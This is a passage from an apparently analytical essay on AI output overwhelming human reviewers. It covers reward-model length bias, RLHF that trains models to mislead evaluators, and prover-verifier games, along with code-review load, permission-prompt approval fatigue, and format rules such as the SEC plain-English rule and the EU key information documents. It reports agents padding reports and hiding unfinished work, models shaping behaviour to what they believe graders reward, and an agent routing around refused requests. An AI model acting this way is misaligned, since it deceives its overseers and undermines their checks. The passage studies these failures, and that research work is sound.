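exactly as much as the convoluted answer. A heavier penalty for rejected answers wouldn't separate them, because raters approve both 70% of the time. So I'd expect the problem to be worst on tasks that the system often gets wrong and raters struggle to check.

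### Length in reward models

Most early research on this kind of selection looked at length. Three claims about length are easy to confuse: that models write long responses, that longer responses get more approval, and that models write long responses in order to get approval. Only the third is about intent, and the first two can be true without it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training raised the average length of answers to general questions from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When they compared answers of similar length, 2% of the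 gain remained for general questions, 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for getting close to a target length. On general questions, AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting answers to the untrained system's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after standard training. The judges may have been biased towards length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight untrained answers won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer still. Training for length apparently also taught the system something else that the judges liked.

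Removing the bias toward longer answers was difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by length, the reward model's scores for answers to general questions stopped rising with length, but its accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the original model had learned about people's preferences seems to have been that they like longer answers.

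### Training that made people worse at checking

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers to test whether training makes mistakes harder for people to find. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

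For the question-answering task, the researchers trained one model with a general reward model, built from votes on a public website, and another with a reward model built for the task. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
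|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. With the reward model for the task, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

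The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic wrote and ran tests instead, and the programs often passed them all. The reward during training depended only on two tests, so readability had no direct effect on it.

People had only three minutes for the questions, far too little time to read 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely largely on the model's argument. The models were also small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters. But in a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less, which suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than training in general.

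### Evidence from newer models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the wording of answers. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark about selling products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

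Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes this happening in long projects, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When a model left parts of a large task unfinished, its report often contained a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and omitted or played down what was missing. AI reviewers sometimes believed these reports, occasionally even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Runs that cheated looked better than runs that didn't, even though they accomplished less.

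The post attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. It is the account of one heavy user who gives the models unusually difficult work with little supervision, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic has since released newer models. The post gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but rated it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result.

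### Correcting for length

Developers now have several ways to remove the effect of length from a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists dividing the reward by the length of the response, training the reward model to ignore length, and estimating the effect afterwards and subtracting it.

Dividing a reward by the answer's length can easily overcorrect for wordiness. Suppose a correct answer of 400 words has a reward of 8 and a wrong one of 100 words has a reward of 3. The wrong answer then scores higher, with 0.03 per word against 0.02. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found overcorrection in practice when it tested reward models on maths questions, comparing wordy correct answers with short wrong ones. An older reward model favoured wordiness, but some of the best current ones penalised it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes this kind of overcorrection to how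 developers select training data by length. It also warns that correcting one bias can redirect the pressure of training elsewhere.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore corrects for several features at once, including length, paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks. That wouldn't help with the two wrong answers above if they had the same length and layout. The convoluted one would keep its advantage, because raters would still miss its mistake more often.

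Public rankings have had to deal with the same bias in people. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced a correction for style in August of that year. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds differences in style to the statistical model that turns votes into scores. With length alone, the model is

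$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B},$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ the length of its answer, and $\gamma$ the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33.

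The full correction also covers headings, bold type and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. This is good evidence that longer answers get more votes, but weaker evidence that length itself is the reason, because longer answers may also be better. The padded peer reviews that Goldberg and colleagues tested are stronger evidence that length itself matters, because only the length varied.

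The corrections have kept changing. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently for search answers, so in August 2025 the site went back to uncorrected scores for its search ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another public ranking, which corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. In October 2026 Arena added a ranking based on failures in real agent sessions, including "deceptive completion". That ranking comes closer to addressing hard-to-check work, because a correction for style can't show that an agent skipped part of the job.

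### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

A developer can reward answers that a weaker checker can verify, instead of penalising features that mislead raters. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to get the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer, as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with the original model's solutions. Rewarding only correctness can therefore make a model's output longer and harder to check, even when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

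The alternative is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including the prover's from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do.

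A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next, so it tends to stop working. The helpful prover also gets no reward for a convincing mistake. This removes the advantage that the convoluted answer had in the example, but only because the researchers knew the correct answer to every problem.

After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's. The prover kept about half of the performance gain that training for correctness alone would have brought. This loss is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover's accuracy was 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

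The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier had been trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the game became unstable. People also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot as the rounds went on, although Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the human study may have had design flaws. The training that makes honest solutions clearer may therefore also produce a model that is good at fooling people.

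Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a pair. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model they trained with a version of the original game reached only 22.3%, possibly in part because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. Training also penalised the rewriting model for making the solver's wrong answers convincing. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A rewritten solution also may not show how the solver reached its answer, which matters if the reviewer wants to know what an agent did as well as whether its result is right.

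Later work suggests the tension between performance and clarity extends beyond one set of maths problems. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training a model only for correctness made its reasoning less legible, as scored by another AI model. Training it to reason in a way other models could follow kept legibility high.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Among 12 models, those that solved more problems tended to write reasoning that was slightly less useful to the weak models. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh for usefulness, though Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first.

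Shorter reasoning wasn't easier to use. The model with the longest reasoning ranked second for usefulness, and one of the models with the shortest reasoning ranked last. A short trace can leave out steps that a weaker reader needs, so rewarding brevity doesn't necessarily reward work that is easy to check. However, these readers were AI models, which don't get tired of reading as people do.

### Do models write for approval?

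None of this shows that a model writes at length to win approval. A model that aims for approval and one that has only learned a rewarded habit behave alike as long as the grader rewards the habit. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model for reward-seeking. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

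| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly adopted the coding style they believed the grader preferred. This is strong evidence that training can produce a model that aims for a grader's approval. But these versions had no safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently. The experiments also didn't vary output length.

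The same method could test length, using one copy of the model that believes graders prefer long reports and another that believes they prefer short ones. If both wrote equally long reports, length would look like a habit, and changing what training rewards should fix it. If the lengths differed, a penalty for length might teach the model to be brief only when it expects a grader who penalizes length.

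Other evidence suggests that misleading output often isn't deliberate. Wen and colleagues applied a detection method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them. On their own models, it did little better than chance. This fits the idea that their models weren't knowingly deceiving anyone, though the method may not work on other models.

Redwood Research likewise suspects learned habits and motivated reasoning rather than a deliberate plan. When the user asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It could evidently work out that the job was unfinished, but it may not have considered the question while writing its report. A reviewer can ask that question in much less time than it takes to search a long report for what is missing.

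## What reviewers of AI-written code and agent work read

A reviewer can ask an agent in a few seconds whether it finished the job, but still has to judge the work, and there is much more of it than there used to be. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that the number of lines per change merged by a person at Meta rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

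### Where the load comes from

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. By then the total number of changes had tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

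The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This resembles the model of a reviewer with a fixed capacity for attention, except that the reviewer in the model spread her attention evenly over the longer queue, while these reviewers seem to have concentrated theirs on a few changes. However, reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment.

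Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers what makes their work harder. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others, about 9% of those they invited. Between 242 and 317 people compared how often they met each problem with how often they had met it before AI-assisted coding:

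| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context the reviewer needed | 20% | 47% |

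Descriptions of code changes have improved, presumably because AI systems now write many of them, but authors have become less able to answer questions about their own changes. A good description is therefore no longer much evidence that the author understands the code. One interviewee had also stopped being lenient with colleagues whose code usually worked, because nobody could tell how much of a change the colleague had written. Every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

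Much of the pressure on reviewers comes from people. Interviewees described managers who assume AI makes the whole job faster, and performance reviews that count merged changes. Some code authors passed a reviewer's comments to their agent and sent back whatever it produced.

Respondents who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16). This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because reviewers with the longest queues may have had the most reason to try it, as one interviewee said of the review agent he built. Of those who answered, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

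Meta responded by removing human reviewers from some reviews. A model scores each change's risk of causing an incident, and other automated checks determine whether a low-risk change can go in without human review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so reading only the flagged changes would be a good use of a reviewer's time.

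The changes this system approves cause far fewer incidents than the rest, but that is to be expected if it approves only the safest ones. The system also gives senders a reason to make a change look routine. Some automated sources with a clean record can get riskier changes approved, because their changes only have to be in the safer half of all changes, while those from other sources have to be in the safest fifth.

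### Plans, tests and a quick look

When people do review an agent's work, they often read something other than the work itself. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers used agents regularly, mostly for small tasks. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, and they took several shortcuts when checking the result.

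Many participants treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One looked at the plan, raised any objections and didn't care what happened in between. Developers often know the plan well because they spend a lot of time agreeing on it with the agent, but it only describes what the agent meant to do. It won't show whether the agent skipped a step or did something extra.

Some participants took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. One found it easier to review test results than to read the code, and another thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Someone would still have to judge the tests, which the agent may also have written. Relying on tests is also risky because wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' trained models often passed the evaluators' own tests.

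Participants also skimmed, looking over a list of function names or comparing the changes with the agent's own summary. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although two similar models can easily make the same mistake.

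Participants took these shortcuts only on some work. One read and approved every line of "serious" software, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. The rational inattention model predicts this when the stakes differ. With 17 participants, the study shows that these shortcuts exist among experienced users but not how common they are.

### Checks that miss the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what such checking achieves. After 12 interviews about everyday AI use, they had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the checks that participants had to run. The instructions said these checks covered only basic functionality.

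One of these tasks was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero. Across all 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, participants got this far:

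| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Most of the failures came from checks too general to find anything, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

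Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 79% of the misses with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Review time was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed it and 5.8 when they didn't. This doesn't show that requiring longer reviews would help, because finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

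After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but it still suggests that showing reviewers what they missed can help, even though the feedback hardly changed participants' confidence.

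These were short exercises with little at stake, and one participant said he would have checked more in a serious task. The defects also varied a lot in difficulty: participants fixed 8% of one kind and 75% of another. The overall rate of 39% is therefore weak evidence of how professional reviewers perform. The finding that people can check actively, feel sure and still miss the defect seems likely to hold more widely.

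### Approving an agent's actions

While it works, a coding agent may also ask for permission to run a command, open a file or install a program. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may not appear in the finished code, so even a perfect code review could miss them.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts in actual products show the raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a list of changes would. A short command can be as opaque as a long one. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

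The same paper analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information to judge the action (some reports involve both). The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to measure how often approval works.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't click through everything. They may be saving their attention for decisions where it matters more, or they may find a plan easier to judge than a command.

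Planting a dangerous command can help show whether reviewers approve an agent's actions out of carelessness or justified trust. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

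This decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after many requests. But testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the decline. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could be several times as careful and still approve many dangerous commands.

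*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit or a need to keep moving, as well as from fatigue. New Claude Code users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes, so some of them have probably switched from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong.

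Refusing a request doesn't always settle the matter. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. Suppose that a careful user refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and that the agent finds three ways of asking for the same thing. If she judges each request separately, the chance that she approves at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%.$$

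The agent needn't be trying to wear her down. Looking for another route after an obstacle is usually what makes it useful.

### Do reviewers become careless or learn to trust?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise.

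Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That argument seems weak to me. Reviewers comment mostly when they object to something, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read as closely as before. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they concede that the agents may have improved.

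Reviewers who read less are not necessarily careless, since a rationally inattentive reviewer stops reading once the share of good items is high enough. In the open-source AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, comments per line fell for changes without signs of AI use as well as for those with them. People reviewed a smaller share of the AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor a suitable weight.

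Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the skills oversight requires. Someone who only approves work gets less practice in doing it, and so gets worse at noticing mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, they reward whatever a tired or unpractised reviewer lets through, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The same kind of selection favoured the convoluted wrong answer over the plain one, but here the reviewer also gets worse over time.

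Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved within one session. Much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks such as essay writing. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction that none of these studies has tested.

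Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations", since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Findings from the company in He and colleagues' study give this view some support. Human review decreased there, but the share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, so they are better evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

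None of these studies shows an AI system exploiting reviewers' shortcuts on purpose. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects, Anthropic planted the dangerous commands, and the volume of code at the companies came largely from people trying to produce more. But a sender could exploit the shortcuts deliberately, and training that rewards approval could lead an agent to exploit them without intending to.

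The reviewer from the earlier example, with 95% good items and a reading cost of 1 per nat, shows how a shortcut can be sensible and still leave her exposed. Suppose that she gets tests that take her no effort, which every good item passes and 80% of bad items fail. The chance that an item that passes is good is then

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2} \approx 0.990.$$

This is above 0.988, the point where she stops reading, so she accepts everything that passes. Now suppose that the agent learns to make bad code that passes the tests, and she doesn't know it:

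| What she relies on | Bad items accepted per 1,000 | Payoff per item, less effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, without tests | 11 | 0.785 |
| Tests that 80% of bad items fail | 10 | 0.910 |
| The same tests, after every bad item learns to pass | 50 | 0.750 |

At first, a reviewer who relies on the tests accepts about as many bad items as she did when she read the work herself, but she saves effort and no longer rejects good items by mistake. Once the bad items pass the tests too, she does worse than if she had never had the tests. Since every item now passes, the results look better than before, and she has no reason to start reading again until someone discovers the defects.

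## Length limits and plain-language rules

A reviewer is more likely to read the work itself if it is shorter and easier to follow. Regulators and software projects try to encourage this with format rules, which control how a sender presents information rather than what the sender must disclose. A format rule protects the reviewer only if it stops the tactic the sender would otherwise use and takes more effort to evade than to obey.

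### Four kinds of rule and how senders respond

| Rule | Tactic it blocks | How a sender can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the length of a submission | Padding | Split the submission, move material to an annex or compress the wording |
| Cap on the number of submissions | Flooding the queue | Combine several submissions or open more accounts |
| Wording rule | Obscure language | Make the item itself complex and describe it in plain words |
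| Fixed template | Burying or reordering key facts | Design the item to look good in the boxes |

A cap on length has to be tight enough to change what the reviewer does. In the earlier example of a sender that hides one relevant topic among irrelevant ones, the reviewer gives up sorting at about 37 topics, so a limit of 30 protects her but a limit of 50 doesn't. A limit of 10 also saves her effort. Catching bad items is worth 0.2 per item, and after subtracting the effort of sorting, she keeps 0.145 of that under a limit of 10, compared with 0.045 under a limit of 30.

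An agent can meet a limit on changed lines by moving risky code into an outside package that the change installs. The reviewer then sees three new lines but not the thousands in the package. Packing more claims into fewer words is harder to spot. When Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to be brief, it used about half as many words but dropped only a third of its claims, so it made 30 claims per thousand words instead of 21. A reviewer who has to check every claim therefore saves less time than the drop in word count suggests.

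Splitting a change can hide how its parts act together. If a 1,500-line change to the login system arrives as three 500-line changes, three maintainers may each approve one without anyone seeing the whole. Contributors sometimes have another reason to split their work. A commenter in the forum discussion *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era* points out that an agent can move its user up a project's contributor rankings by producing many small changes of little value.

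A cap on the number of submissions forces the sender to choose. Suppose an agent has written 12 changes, of which three are sound, and its user may submit only three. If the user has checked the changes, the reviewer gets the three sound ones. If nobody has checked them and the user picks three at random, an average of 0.75 will be sound. That is still a quarter of what the reviewer reads, so the cap saves her time but doesn't improve the quality of the submissions.

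A plain-language rule reduces opacity, but a sender can still describe forty interacting parts in forty clear sentences. Persson therefore thinks format rules can stop obfuscation but not complexification. A template stops the sender from choosing which facts come first, but the sender can also see from it exactly what the reviewer will look at. Persson gives the example of plastics labelled "BPA Free". Consumers had learned to avoid the chemical BPA, but the substitute ingredients in these plastics caused similar health problems.

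### Plain English for investors

In October 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies to use plain English in prospectuses, the documents that offer securities to investors. It encouraged the same style in all other filings, as Loughran and McDonald explain in *Regulation and financial disclosure* (2014). The rule calls for short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, without legal jargon or multiple negatives. But it applied only to "the front portion of the prospectus", according to IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016), so a company could leave the later pages as dense as before.

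Enforcing such a rule requires a measure of clarity. A common one is the Fog Index:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \times (\text{average words per sentence} + \text{percentage of words with three or more syllables}).$$

A text with 40-word sentences and 20% long words scores 24 on the Fog index. Splitting each sentence into four lowers the score to 12, even if the explanation is no better. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014), Loughran and McDonald argue that the index is poorly suited to business writing because many long business words, such as "corporation" and "management", are familiar to investors. They note that the SEC had considered using the index to find poorly written documents.

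Loughran and McDonald found that an annual report's file size was a better guide to its readability than the Fog Index. If so, a rule about sentences may miss a large part of the problem, because a company can follow it and still file a 300-page report.

The evidence that clearer writing helps investors is only suggestive. *Measuring Readability in Financial Text* (Loughran, 2010) reported that improved readability in annual reports, measured using the SEC's plain-English guidance, was associated with more trading by small investors. It was also associated with better corporate governance, so clear writing may just be a sign of a company that treats its shareholders well. Small investors who trade more also don't necessarily make better decisions.

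### Three pages with fixed headings

The EU prescribes much more of the document. *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014) requires a key information document for many investment products sold to the public, such as those whose returns depend on other assets. It combines three of the four kinds of rule: the document may fill at most three sides of A4, must use clear and succinct language, and must follow fixed headings in a fixed order. The company's logo must not distract from the text. The earlier *Commission Regulation (EU) No 583/2010* (2010) allowed investment funds only two pages.

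Some provisions address ways of getting around a length cap. The document can't refer readers to marketing material, and can refer them to other documents only for information related to what the regulation requires. The seller must also state the total of all costs, both in money and as a percentage. This works against splitting a price into many small charges, as the landlord did with the rent.

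The regulation is weaker when the product is complicated. If a product offers so many investment options that their details won't fit in one concise document, the seller may describe the options generically and say where to find the rest. A seller can therefore qualify for looser rules by adding options. Some products must carry a warning that they are "not simple and may be difficult to understand", but the warning doesn't make them easier to judge.

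The European Union's regulation also gives some protection to sellers who keep the document brief. Investors can't sue over the document alone unless it is misleading, inaccurate, inconsistent with the contract or missing required content. Without such protection, a cautious lawyer has good reason to include everything, as Wagner found with comments to American agencies.

Consumer tests helped shape the boxes in the template. The European Commission (2017) reported that a simple scale combining all risks worked best, and that simple tables worked best for costs and possible returns. Many people had trouble with more complex displays, including graphics. *Consumer testing services* (2020) describes a later experiment that randomly assigned 7,684 people in five countries to versions of the document for different products. Participants took 22.7 minutes on average to complete the test, probably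 much longer than many investors spend on a document that a salesperson hands them. Such tests can measure how well people understand a layout they have read, but not how many buyers will read it.

Companies may also produce documents that are less useful than the format allows. In *Do key investor information documents enhance retail investors' understanding of financial products?*, people rated companies' documents as only moderately suitable for understanding a product's main features. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, doubts that making information sheets shorter and clearer will solve the problem.

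Banks also have a reason to keep products complicated. Vallée (2016) analysed the payoff formulas of 55,000 European investment products for households and found that complexity rose between 2002 and 2010. The more complex products appeared to earn more for the banks that distributed them. These banks weren't responding to the EU's three-page rule, which the EU adopted in 2014. But a rule that changes only how products are described doesn't remove the incentive to keep them complicated.

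A planned revision would add a "Product at a glance" section to the document and might let companies present the information in layers. The law firm Linklaters expects most of the changes to apply from around the second quarter of 2029.

### Clear instructions under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk AI systems to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that the organisations using the systems can understand. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Making instructions more complete tends to make them less concise, and the article has no rule for balancing the two.

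Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard the output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management. Companies therefore have little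 official guidance on what counts as concise.

Article 13 also covers the manual rather than the work an overseer reviews. A company could supply a clear ten-page manual for a system that sends its overseer 500 pages of output a day. Article 14 is more relevant, since nobody can effectively oversee output that is too long to check, but it sets no length limit. Most coding agents probably fall outside both articles, because ordinary software development isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

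### DataFusion's queue

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running queries on data, had about 300 open pull requests (proposed code changes) in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, describes this growth in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled from June to October. Tim Saucer, another reviewer, writes in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* (2026) that he got three AI-written solutions to the same problem in one day.

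Lamb used to feel that every contributor deserved a review, because opening a pull request took effort and so showed commitment. Agents broke that link, just as they break the link between a long report and careful work. The project and its maintainers responded with several changes:

- Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
- The project turns away fully autonomous agents and closes unsupervised contributions sooner.
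- Maintainers close pull requests more readily when authors ignore comments or reply with unedited AI output.
- Tests run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance instead of the project's.
- Lamb goes through pull requests that others have approved and asks for changes more often.

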